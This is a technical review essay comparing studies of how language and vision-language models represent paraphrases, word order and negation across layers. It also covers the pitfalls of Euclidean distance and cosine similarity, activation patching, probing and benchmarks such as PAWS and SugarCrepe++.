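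Moving the template's closing instruction to the beginning always moved the representation further than a small change near the end did. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, a synonym had more effect in the second half of the template than in the first. In the largest Qwen1.5 model, it had more effect in the first half, and in the larger Llama model the two effects were about equal. The older families showed no such shift. The paper's main text reports that changes of word order produced larger distances than synonyms, but an appendix reports the opposite in every case.

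### Neighbours that agree in the middle layers

Acevedo and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They started from about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words and had ChatGPT write a paraphrase of each with a different grammatical structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They discarded pairs with too many words in common. They represented each sentence by the vectors of its last three tokens, either averaged or joined end to end.

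Their measure does not use the distance between a sentence and its own paraphrase. It asks whether the paraphrases have the same neighbours as the originals:

1. For each original sentence, find the nearest other original.
2. Rank the paraphrases by their distance from the first sentence's paraphrase, and note the rank of the second sentence's paraphrase.
3. Do the same in the other direction, starting from the paraphrases.

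With N sentences,

similarity = 1 − 2 × (average rank) / N

If the two sets of representations are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and the similarity is 0, rising to almost 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. The measure is fairly lenient between these extremes. With 2,000 sentences, a similarity of 0.8 means the matching neighbour ranks only 200th on average.

In DeepSeek-V3, this similarity was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern. In Gemma3-12B, the similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped deeply. English sentences and their translations into six other languages were slightly more similar than paraphrases were, and their similarity changed across the layers in much the same way. A sentence and its Chinese or Arabic translation share almost no tokens, so overlapping vocabulary can't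 explain that result.

In a second test, Acevedo and colleagues did compare each sentence with its own paraphrase. They ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to each original and counted how often the right one came in the top three. This would happen less than 0.2% of the time by chance. At the best layer, it happened 85% of the time in DeepSeek-V3, 91% in Qwen2-7B and 55% in Gemma3-12B.

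They then averaged the representations of each sentence's six translations and removed the component of the English sentence's representation along this average. In DeepSeek-V3, the success rate fell from 85% to 66%. When they used the average for an unrelated sentence instead, it fell only to 83%. The translations contain no English wording, so paraphrases are findable at least partly because they share meaning. This is good evidence that, for short sentences, some middle layers place a paraphrase closer to the original than nearly all the alternatives.

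### How distance and similarity can rise together

If two vectors both have length L and their cosine is c, the distance between them is

d = L √(2 − 2c)

With L = 10 and c = 0.5, the distance is 10. With L = 200 and c = 0.94, it is about 69. The second pair is almost seven times as far apart, yet its vectors point in much more similar directions. Something like this may happen in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received and the vectors tend to get longer with depth. The distance of 70 in Llama 3.2 3B is therefore compatible with almost any cosine:

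| Length of both vectors | Cosine at a distance of 70 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 0.98 |

Acevedo and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances, so growth in length could not affect their result. Liu and Chu evidently did not scale the language models' vectors, because they report distances above 2, the maximum between two vectors of length 1. But they did scale the vectors of the image network they contrast with the language models, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. In that network, the distance between images of the same class fell through the first three of four stages. Because only the image network's vectors were scaled, this fall and the rise in the language models do not show that the two kinds of network behave differently. The image network's distances also rose again in the fourth stage, just before the output.

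Besides length, the studies differ in how they measure closeness. Acevedo and colleagues' neighbour measure stays the same if all the paraphrases shift together. If four sentences lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line and their paraphrases lie at 100, 101, 103 and 107, every sentence is 100 away from its paraphrase, but the neighbours match perfectly, so the measure gives its highest possible value. A template can cause such a shift because it adds the same words to every question. Liu and Chu's distance would register the whole shift, while the neighbour measure would register little or none of it.

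### Different tokens, different starting points

The results also differ in the first layers, where Liu and Chu find prompts close together while Acevedo and colleagues find paraphrases dissimilar. The choice of tokens probably explains most of the difference.

Liu and Chu write h as a single vector, and the natural choice is the state at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. Several of their templates end in the same word, "Answer:". When two prompts share this ending, their last-token vectors are the same before the first layer, apart from any information about position, so the distance between them is 0 or nearly 0. That distance will almost inevitably grow as attention brings in the rest of the prompt, as it would for two unrelated questions with the same ending. Acevedo and colleagues, by contrast, compared endings such as "observe the rules" and "followed with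 care", which differ before the first layer and can become more alike only through information from other words.

A rising distance between paraphrases is therefore evidence of dispersal only if it rises faster than the distance between prompts with different meanings. Liu and Chu did not report that comparison. Acevedo and colleagues included a control in which randomly matched sentences had a similarity of about 0 at every layer.

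Some of the distance between templates may also be appropriate. The next token is likely to be a letter after a template that ends with "Answer:", but it may well be a line break after one that ends with the last option. Separating the two prompts near the output should therefore help a model predict text, even though they contain the same question. In Liu and Chu's analysis, the template affected the model's score for the next token more than the question did in every model except the two smallest GPT-2 models.

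The reverse holds when the template stays fixed. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked models to rate their agreement with policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and reworded only the statements. Rewording that kept the meaning, such as changing active to passive, typically shifted Gemma-3-4B's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while switching to a different policy shifted it by 2.1 to 2.3 points. Repeated sampling with the same prompt moved the rating by less than half a point, so the effect of wording was more than noise. Wording had a smaller effect in the 12-billion-parameter version.

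Next-token prediction might also explain why Acevedo and colleagues saw similarity fall at the last layer. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages where they knew exactly which properties the inputs shared. Near the output, the representations mostly grouped inputs by the token to be predicted, while earlier layers could still group them by shared properties such as colour or shape. These models are far simpler than DeepSeek-V3, but they show how one network can bring related inputs together at one depth and separate them at another.

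### Does the bound hold for differences this large?

Liu and Chu's bound is better evidence than the raw distance in that it doesn't change when a layer only rescales its vectors. If a layer doubled the length of every vector and changed nothing else, Δh would double, but the gradient would halve because each unit of movement would have half the effect, so their product would stay the same. Longer vectors alone therefore can't explain why the bound rises in all 11 models. In some of the Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance drops suddenly at certain layers while the gradient jumps, as one would expect if those layers shortened the vectors.

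But the derivation discards a remainder of the order of ‖Δh‖², on the grounds that prompts with the same meaning lie close together. The distance of 70 undermines that assumption. (Whether 70 is large depends on how quickly the gradient changes over that distance, which Liu and Chu did not measure.) A toy model with a single number z as its hidden state shows what can go wrong. Let it give the correct answer the probability

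π = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one prompt gives z = 5 and the other z = −5, so their log-probabilities differ by exactly 5. At z = 5, the gradient is only 0.0067 because the model is already almost certain. The formula therefore gives an "upper bound" of 0.0067 × 10 = 0.067, but the actual difference is 75 times as large. At z = −5, the gradient is 0.993 and the formula gives 9.9, which is a valid bound but about twice the actual difference. As with the Jacobian, a guaranteed bound would need the largest gradient anywhere along the path.

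The formula also has a problem in the early layers. If h is the state at the last token, two prompts that both end in "Answer:" can have a Δh of 0 before the first layer, so the formula gives a bound of 0. The outputs still differ because later layers read from the other tokens, which are different. The single-token formula covers the whole effect only at the end of the network. Part of the rise in the bound may therefore reflect information moving into the last token rather than prompts moving apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors, and they plan to add second-order terms.

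### Setting the difference to zero

Their most direct evidence is an intervention. They ran one version of a prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other version, and let the remaining layers run as usual. This sets Δh to 0 at that layer. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the average difference in log-probability fell as follows:

| Layer of the replacement | Difference in log-probability | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
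|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12 |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference fell in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice datasets, and later replacements always reduced it more.

If the replacement had covered every token, the remaining layers would have received identical inputs and the difference would have been exactly 0. The remaining 0.73 suggests that other tokens still carried the original wording. Huang and colleagues replaced states only at the last token, since two wordings often have different numbers of tokens and the other positions don't line up. They too found that replacing states in middle-to-late layers restored the original rating best.

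That pattern is almost inevitable. The final token's state at the last layer completely determines the output, so copying it there must remove the whole difference in output. Copying it earlier gives the other tokens more layers in which to bring that difference back. Both experiments show that the last token's state carries much of the effect of wording, and at what depth. They don't show that the effect depends on the distance between the states, because copying a state removes every difference between them, whatever its size or direction.

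### What cosine similarity can hide

Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity may not settle whether language models bring paraphrases together. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but it depends on things that may have nothing to do with meaning.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from their dot product. Suppose a user has the vector (2, 3) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 5 and −1. If every film's first coordinate is ten times as large and every user's first coordinate is ten times smaller, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the films does not:

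| Version | User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Scores | Cosine between films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0 |
| First coordinate rescaled | (0.2, 3) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0.98 |
| Second coordinate rescaled | (2, 0.3) | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | 5 and −1 | −0.98 |

Steck and colleagues proved that one common training objective does not fix this scaling at all, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one allowed scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common objective penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scaling, but it is still unclear whether the resulting cosines are the best guide to similarity.

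The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but a transformer's coordinates can't be rescaled quite as freely. Its normalisation layers divide each vector by a measure of its overall size, so rescaling one coordinate affects all the others. The more general lesson still applies, because ordinary training rewards a language model for predicting text, and it can do this well without its cosines matching anyone's judgement of similarity.

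Language models' hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so they all point in roughly the same direction (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026, *From Associations to Activations*). Suppose every vector is the sum of a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 3 at right angles to it. Two unrelated sentences, whose individual parts are at right angles to each other, have a cosine of 100/109, or 0.92. Two paraphrases whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.8 have an overall cosine of 0.98. Both values look high, and the difference between them looks trivial. In such a model, the cosine of 0.94 in the earlier example would mean that the two prompts were hardly more alike than unrelated ones.

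Schiekiera and colleagues dealt with this by subtracting the average vector before computing the cosines, which would restore the values of 0 and 0.8 in the example. Acevedo and colleagues did the same in their test with the top three paraphrases. They also cut off extreme coordinates, because a few very large ones can dominate the result. If one coordinate is 100 in every vector and 1,000 others vary independently with a typical size of 1, any two vectors have a cosine of about 0.91.

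Euclidean distance does not have this weakness, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the part they share. In the narrow-cone example, the unrelated sentences are 4.2 apart and the paraphrases 1.9. Neither measure is better for every purpose, because changes in length distort raw distances across layers and a shared direction distorts raw cosines within a layer.

### Does distance predict what a model will do?

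For single words, the arrangement of a model's hidden states is related to its behaviour. Schiekiera and colleagues asked eight open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to choose the two words most closely related to a given noun from a list of 16. They covered all combinations of 5,000 nouns to find out which words each model treated as similar. These choices matched the similarities between the model's hidden states better than its free associations did, and they helped to predict hidden-state similarities for words left out of the analysis. But a correlation over thousands of words doesn't show whether the distance between two particular prompts predicts a change of answer.

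Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small open models to count how many times "apple" occurs in a list that repeats the word ten times. Llama 3.2 3B gave three different answers to five wordings of this instruction. Venkatesh also converted the hidden state entering layer 26 of 28 directly into scores for possible numbers, to see which number scored highest at that point.

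| Wording | Number ahead before layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 10 | 14 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 |
| Simple instruction | 8 | 8 |
| "How many" question | 10 | 10 |
| Instruction to tally | 8 | 10 |

Two wordings had the right number ahead before layer 26, but one of them ended with 14. Three others had 8 ahead, and one of those ended with the right answer. The leading number was not enough to predict the final answer, even this late in the network.

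With the original wording, the feedforward part of layer 26 produced the wrong answer by replacing 10 with 14. When Venkatesh replaced that part's output with its average output on lists of ten different words, the answer changed to 11, which is closer but still wrong. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces, which a reader would hardly regard as a change to the question, restored the correct answer.

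Venkatesh argues that the model represents the count correctly but fails to pass it on to the output. A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly in the early and middle layers and still quite accurately in the last one. However, the number of apples also determines the length of the prompt, so the probe may have picked up the length instead. The layer-26 result does not depend on the probe.

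Venkatesh did not measure how far apart the five wordings lie, so the study doesn't show whether distance would have predicted the answers. This would be easy to check. Five wordings make ten pairs, only two of which share an answer. If distance predicts behaviour, those two pairs should be the closest. If the ten distances were in random order, the chance of this would be 1 in 45. One task with five wordings would still be a very small sample.

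There is a general reason to doubt that distance alone is enough. A model's answer changes when another token overtakes the leading one, and this depends on the size of the lead and on the direction in which the representation moves. Suppose that "10" leads "14" by 0.1 and that the gradient of this lead has length 0.5. A movement of length 1 straight against the gradient reduces the lead by about 0.5 and changes the answer. A movement of length 70 that is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a cosine of −0.001, reduces the lead by only about 0.035, and the answer stays the same. (Both figures assume that the gradient stays constant along the way.)

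### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A fair test would apply both studies' measures to the same prompts in the same models. This is feasible because both teams have published their code, and Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-V3 are open. The prompts would need to include Liu and Chu's templates and full paraphrases like those of Acevedo and colleagues. As controls, they would also need to include different questions in the same template and small edits that reverse the meaning, such as an added "not". All the prompts should end in the same words, so that differences in the expected next token don't affect the result.

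At every layer, the researchers would record the vectors' lengths, their distances, and their cosines with and without the average vector removed, both at the last token and averaged over all tokens. The most informative figure would be a ratio:

R = average distance between paraphrases / average distance between unrelated prompts

with both distances taken at the same layer and token. Making every vector longer by the same factor leaves R unchanged, and so does adding the same vector to all of them. Suppose the distance between paraphrases grows from 10 to 70 while the distance between unrelated prompts grows from 12 to 200. R then falls from 0.83 to 0.35, so the model gathers paraphrases although the distance between them has increased sevenfold. If the distance between unrelated prompts grows only from 12 to 75, R rises to 0.93, and Liu and Chu's claim of dispersal is correct. The results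 of Acevedo and colleagues suggest that R falls towards the middle layers, at least for short sentences. For long prompts read at the last token, the published figures don't favour either outcome.

Testing whether distance affects behaviour requires a different intervention from copying a whole state. The researchers could move one prompt's state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way towards the other's, and compare the effects with those of equally long moves in random directions. If distance itself causes prompt sensitivity, the random moves should change the output about as much as the moves towards the other state. If only the moves towards the other state have a large effect, the cause lies in a few specific directions, and a model could keep paraphrases far apart in all other directions without answering them differently.

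## Is word order missing from representations or lost when they are compared?

Language models may place paraphrases too far apart, but when phrases differ only in word order, the more common failure is placing them too close together. Many models give "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" almost the same representation, which is an example of excessive invariance.

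There are two competing explanations for why embeddings barely distinguish sentences that contain the same words in a different order. One is that models represent a sentence much like a bag of words, an unordered collection that records which words occur but not how they relate, so the information is missing from the representation. The other is that the representation contains the information, but the usual comparison between embeddings gives it almost no weight. Fixing the first problem requires retraining the model, while fixing the second requires only a better comparison.

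### Pairs made from the same words

Zhang and colleagues created PAWS, the 2019 collection that includes the flight sentences, because existing data did little to train models to use word order. Of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora, only about 1,000 had the same words in both questions, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model could therefore label every pair with matching words a paraphrase and usually be right.

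They made new pairs in two ways. The first was word swapping. A program tagged each word in a sentence by part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organisations. It then kept the order of the tags but rearranged the sentence's words to fit them, using a language model to search for the most natural arrangement other than the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" People corrected or rejected awkward results, and five raters judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. Swapping changed the meaning in 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs.

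Swapped pairs alone would have rewarded the opposite shortcut, answering "not a paraphrase" whenever the words match. Zhang and colleagues therefore also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept results whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. Raters judged 95% of these pairs to be paraphrases. The collection has 108,463 pairs, including some made by recombining sentences from both methods.

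Six models trained on ordinary Quora pairs were right on 83% to 91% of such pairs but only 29% to 39% of the PAWS pairs from Quora. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on PAWS pairs to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged. With the same added data, a model that used only a bag of single words and adjacent word pairs improved from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS pairs.

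About 31% of the PAWS pairs from Quora are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. Before the extra training, the models scored little better than 31%. Afterwards, only BERT and one other model clearly beat 69%.

The results show that BERT can learn to use word order, but not whether its representations already contained that order, since the extra training changed its weights. All six models also date from 2018 or earlier.

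### What an average can preserve

One kind of embedding cannot register order at all. Let v(w) be a fixed vector for the word w, the same in every sentence. The average for a sentence of n words is

e = (1/n) Σ v(w_i)

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so both flight sentences get the same vector e. The distance between their vectors is 0 and the cosine is 1, so no later comparison of the vectors can distinguish the sentences.

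Adding position information does not help by itself. If p_i is a vector for position i, the average becomes

(1/n) Σ (v(w_i) + p_i) = (1/n) Σ v(w_i) + (1/n) Σ p_i

and neither part depends on which word stands where. Order starts to count only when a nonlinear step combines each word with its position before the averaging. Suppose two words have the values 1 and 2, the first position adds 0 and the second adds 1. The sums are 1 + 3 = 4 in one order and 2 + 2 = 4 in the other. But if the network squares each number first, the sums are 1 + 9 = 10 and 4 + 4 = 8. Attention and feedforward layers can combine words with positions in a similar way, so an average of their outputs can register order.

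*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) makes the same point about models such as RoBERTa, which process all the words of a text at once. Position vectors are their only source of order information, and without them the models resemble very large bags of words. (A model that processes text from left to right also gets some order information from the rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones.)

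Shuffling words is a common but crude test of whether a model registers their order. It turns a sentence into nonsense, and the embedding could move only because the text is ungrammatical, without encoding who did what to whom. The flight sentences are a harder case because both are good English.

Shuffling can also have little effect on a model's answers even when the model has access to word order. *Out of Order* (2020) reports that when researchers shuffled the words in the first question of each Quora pair, over 83% of the models' correct answers stayed the same. Some of those answers should have stayed the same, because two questions that are not paraphrases do not become paraphrases when one is scrambled. A reader can also often guess what a scrambled question was about.

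Predicting text depends much more on word order than matching pictures with captions does. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021), shuffling all the words in part of the preceding context removed 41% of the usable information when that part was at a middle distance from the predicted words, and 84% when it was far away. Shuffling three-word blocks while keeping the words within each block in order removed 31% and 50%, respectively. How much a model uses word order therefore seems to depend on the task, and matching pictures with captions requires very little word order information.

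### Captions with the right words in the wrong places

The best-known evidence for the bag-of-words explanation comes from models that compare images with text. CLIP, for example, has one encoder for images and another for text, and learns to match each picture with its caption among many. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave four such models a photograph and a choice of captions that contained the same words in different orders.

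In 23,937 cases, the captions differed in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another 28,748, they differed in which object had which property, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would score 50% on both. CLIP scored 62% on properties and averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP and X-VLM scored much higher on properties, at 88% and 87%, but BLIP scored only 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs. In a final test, the models chose between the original caption and four shuffled versions, and they showed little preference for the original.

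Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that training gives these models little reason to represent order. A model needs only the words "horse" and "grass" to pick out the caption of a horse eating grass from captions about kitchens, buses and tennis players. To test this, the researchers shuffled the words within the captions in two standard collections and had the models match the captions with the photographs again. Most models did only slightly worse, and the same was true when the researchers cut each photograph into pieces and rearranged them.

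Some of the errors are too consistent for a true bag-of-words model, though. Such a model has no order information, so it would give "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" the same score and be right about half the time. FLAVA, the fourth model, scored only 25% on relations, and BLIP gave the second, incorrect caption a probability of 81%. These models must therefore embed the two captions differently, but the difference does not match what the picture shows.

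### A reworded caption against a rearranged one

Choosing between two captions tests whether a model notices a change of meaning, but not whether it can ignore a change of wording. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset that tests both. Each of its 4,757 photographs has three captions, two true and one false. For one photograph, the true captions are "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The false one is "A tractor and two boats far from the water", which is closer in wording to the first true caption than the second is. Other false captions swap two objects or two properties, or replace one of them. A language model wrote the second true caption for each photograph, and two experts corrected these captions.

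A model passes the image test if both true captions match the photograph better than the false one does. It passes the text-only test if the two true captions are more similar to each other than either is to the false one. A model that scored captions at random would pass each test a third of the time, because the false caption must rank last of three in the image test and the true pair must be the most similar of the three possible pairs in the text-only test. On swapped objects, people scored 100% on the image test and 96.7% on the text-only test.

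| Model | Objects swapped, image test | Objects swapped, text only | Object replaced, image test | Object replaced, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.2% | 19.7% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| FLAVA | 54.4% | 45.2% | 89.6% | 94.4% |
| Sentence-T5-xl | – | 47.4% | – | 91.0% |

All three models handle a replaced object well and a swapped one badly, as the bag-of-words explanation predicts. Replacing "boats" with "cars" changes the collection of words, while swapping the boats and the tractor barely does. CLIP's 19.7% is even below the level of random scores, because the false caption's wording draws it towards one of the true captions. (A perfect bag of words would score close to 0%, since the false caption would be almost identical to the first true one.)

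Sentence-T5-xl and the other text embedding models in the study never process images, so poor coordination between images and text can't explain their errors. Size alone did not prevent the errors either, since E5-Mistral-7b, which has about 7 billion parameters, scored 33.5% on swapped objects.

### What probes find in CLIP's embeddings

These tests all compare whole embeddings, so they can't show whether an embedding contains the relevant information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, looked for that information directly. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle, and first confirmed that CLIP could hardly tell the correct caption from one with the colours swapped. It scored between 50% and 58% on the test scenes, depending on the dataset.

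They then trained linear probes on CLIP's embeddings without changing CLIP. A probe for cubes, for example, had to predict the cube's colour from eight options. Combinations in the test scenes, such as a red cube, never occurred in training, so memorising the training combinations would not help. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time for image embeddings and 100% for text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing.

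A stricter baseline is an embedding that records both colours in the scene but not which object has which. A probe would then have to guess between the two colours and would score about 50%. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report which colours and shapes were present without linking them, and probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for text. The encoders therefore still held some information about which colour went with which object, perhaps because an encoder retains much of its input even when its task does not require it. Compared with these encoders, CLIP scores 30 points higher for images but only 15 points higher for text, where it reaches 100%.

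Another experiment supports the image result. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and a classifier had to decide from CLIP's embedding whether it also contained one red sphere. Every picture had red objects and spheres, so a list of the colours and shapes present would not help. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. CLIP's own comparison of pictures with captions did no better than guessing.

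The next step was to repair the comparison. CLIP scores a match by the dot product of the image embedding f(x) and the text embedding g(y), after scaling both to length 1. Koishigarina and colleagues inserted a matrix A:

score = f(x) · A g(y)

They trained only the matrix A, using correct captions and versions with the colours or other words swapped. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97% on the three sets of generated scenes. A can't have added the missing information about the colours, because its only input is the text embedding. If the correct and swapped captions had identical embeddings, A would turn them into identical vectors.

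A small example shows how two encoders can both contain a difference that their dot product misses. Let the first coordinate stand for the objects present, and suppose the image encoder records the colour arrangement in the second coordinate but the text encoder records it in the third:

| | Embedding | Dot product with the image | After moving coordinate 3 to coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | (10, 1, 0) | – | – |
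| Correct caption | (10, 0, 1) | 100 | 101 |
| Swapped caption | (10, 0, −1) | 100 | 99 |

Something similar seems to happen in CLIP. The weights of the image probes and the text probes had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20, so the two encoders used largely different directions. Applying the matrix to the text embeddings raised the cosines to between 0.65 and 0.78.

This explains failures between images and text, but CLIP also failed the text-only test in SugarCrepe++, where both embeddings come from the same encoder. Part of the reason may be that real captions are harder than "red cube and blue sphere". But the cosine can also hide a difference between two embeddings from the same encoder. Suppose one coordinate records the topic, another the arrangement and a third the wording. Let a caption be (10, 1, 0), the same caption with its objects swapped (10, −1, 0), and a faithful rewording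 (10, 1, 3). The cosine with the original is 0.98 for the swapped caption and 0.96 for the rewording, so the swapped caption is wrongly ranked as the closer match. A probe that uses only the second coordinate makes no mistakes. Stretching that coordinate by a factor of 10 would lower the first cosine to 0 and raise the second to 0.98.

### A word for "not" that hardly changes the result

Negation poses the same problem as word order. "An umbrella and no person" and "a person and no umbrella" contain the same words, and a bag of words can't record what "no" applies to. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested negated queries on CLIP with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With the query "a X", where X is an object such as an umbrella, a picture with the object outscored a picture without it 88% of the time. With "no X", the picture without the object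 should have scored higher, but it did so only 11.2% of the time. The two queries ranked the pictures in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. Other researchers had further trained six versions of CLIP-style models, most of them to handle negation, but all six stayed below 20%.

To find out whether "not" left any trace in the embeddings, Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many objects. The differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.62, and this shared direction favoured pictures without the object, with an accuracy of 70% where chance is 50%. The text encoder therefore does register the word. They then split each query's embedding t into a part built from the embeddings of the objects it names and a remainder at right angles to that part, and amplified the remainder by a factor λ:

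t_λ = t_objects + λ t_remainder

Negation worked 12% of the time with the ordinary query (λ = 1) and up to about 66% of the time with larger values of λ. This is good evidence that the comparison loses information about simple negation, although 66% is far from reliable.

For queries of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder was also consistent, but it pointed the wrong way, towards pictures that contained the objects. Ranking pictures by the remainder alone was right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it could not help. The fault here is in the embedding itself. One could reverse the sign of the remainder, but a system would first have to detect the "neither" from the text, which is information the embedding was supposed to convey.

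### Negation and exchanged roles in text embeddings

Text embedding models have similar trouble. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a plain negation of the first sentence, such as "The horse is not white" for "The horse is white". When people had rated the original pair as very different, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99.27% of cases.

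That is not obviously a mistake, because a sentence and its negation are about the same thing, and someone searching for white horses may want to see both. It is more serious that, for pairs people had rated as nearly equivalent, the true equivalent was closer than the negation in only 77.25% of cases. Cao reports that giving more weight to the coordinates that best separate negations from paraphrases improves the results significantly without changing the model, as we would expect if the negation is represented but lost in the comparison. He recommends keeping the original weights for tasks where the topic matters more than the negation.

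Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, compared negation with exchanged roles. Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. "The snake bites the tiger" can become "The tiger bites the snake". Another model then discards any result that does not clearly contradict the original. Two people who checked 200 results found that nearly all had a different meaning. A text embedding model fails a case if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. Over 29 models, the failure rates were:

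| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 30.96% |
| Negation added | 29.17% |
| Roles exchanged | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | 10.33% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 8.69% |

The models got about four in five cases right when roles were exchanged. If they were true bags of words, these cases should have been the hardest, because the altered sentence keeps the original's words while a paraphrase usually changes some. The models made more errors on negation and opposites, which do change the words. One reason may be that opposites such as "big" and "small" occur in similar contexts, so models that learn from context give them similar vectors.

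However, the test may be easier than it looks. Generating a sentence from a graph often changes its wording as well, which makes the altered version less similar to the original than a simple swap would. Some of the paraphrases came from PAWS and shared most of their words with the original, which made them easy to rate as more similar to it than the altered version. On these, komninos, a model that averages fixed word vectors and so can't register order, scored 0.89 out of 1 for all the changes combined. On the paraphrases that ChatGPT wrote, which shared far fewer words with the original, komninos scored 0.34 and the best model, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80.

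The same model can therefore look good or bad depending on the test. BGE-base-en-v1.5 scored 0.95 on the PAWS part of Sentence Smith and 0.69 on the ChatGPT part, but passed only 17% of the text-only swapped-object cases in SugarCrepe++. Most of the 29 models are small because Li and colleagues chose them partly for efficiency.

### What would decide between the explanations

Information is strictly missing from an embedding only if no comparison could recover it. A fair test would therefore train the best possible comparison on top of an unchanged encoder, then measure its performance against that of an encoder retrained for the same purpose. The two should do about equally well if the information was lost in the original comparison. If the retrained encoder does much better, the original embeddings lacked information.

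Koishigarina and colleagues came close to this on real photographs. They trained their matrix on COCO captions with words swapped and compared it with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had retrained on similar material. The matrix has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with NegCLIP's 151 million. The last column shows how much of NegCLIP's improvement the matrix achieved.

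| Test | CLIP | CLIP with matrix | NegCLIP | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Relations | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 106% |
| Shuffled captions, Flickr30k | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Shuffled captions, COCO | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 87% |
| Swaps in the original SugarCrepe | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 92% |

CLIP's embeddings therefore already contained most of what retraining gained. But NegCLIP is not an upper limit, since it still gets 29% of the property cases wrong. These figures don't show whether the information needed to get those cases right is missing from both models or present in a form that a linear matrix can't use. A nonlinear comparison of the unchanged embeddings would help to distinguish these possibilities, but it would need a control, such as the encoders trained as bags of words, because a powerful enough probe may find traces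 of order that have no practical use.

Embedding comparisons can't be the only cause, either. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, gave GPT-4o the photographs and captions from SugarCrepe++ and asked which caption was false. GPT-4o processes the image and all the captions together before it answers, so the task doesn't involve taking a cosine between two finished embeddings. It was right in 45% to 71% of cases with swapped objects, depending on the wording of the question and the order of the captions, but in 83% to 96% of cases with a replaced object. Some of the errors may come from misreading the picture, and newer models may make fewer errors.

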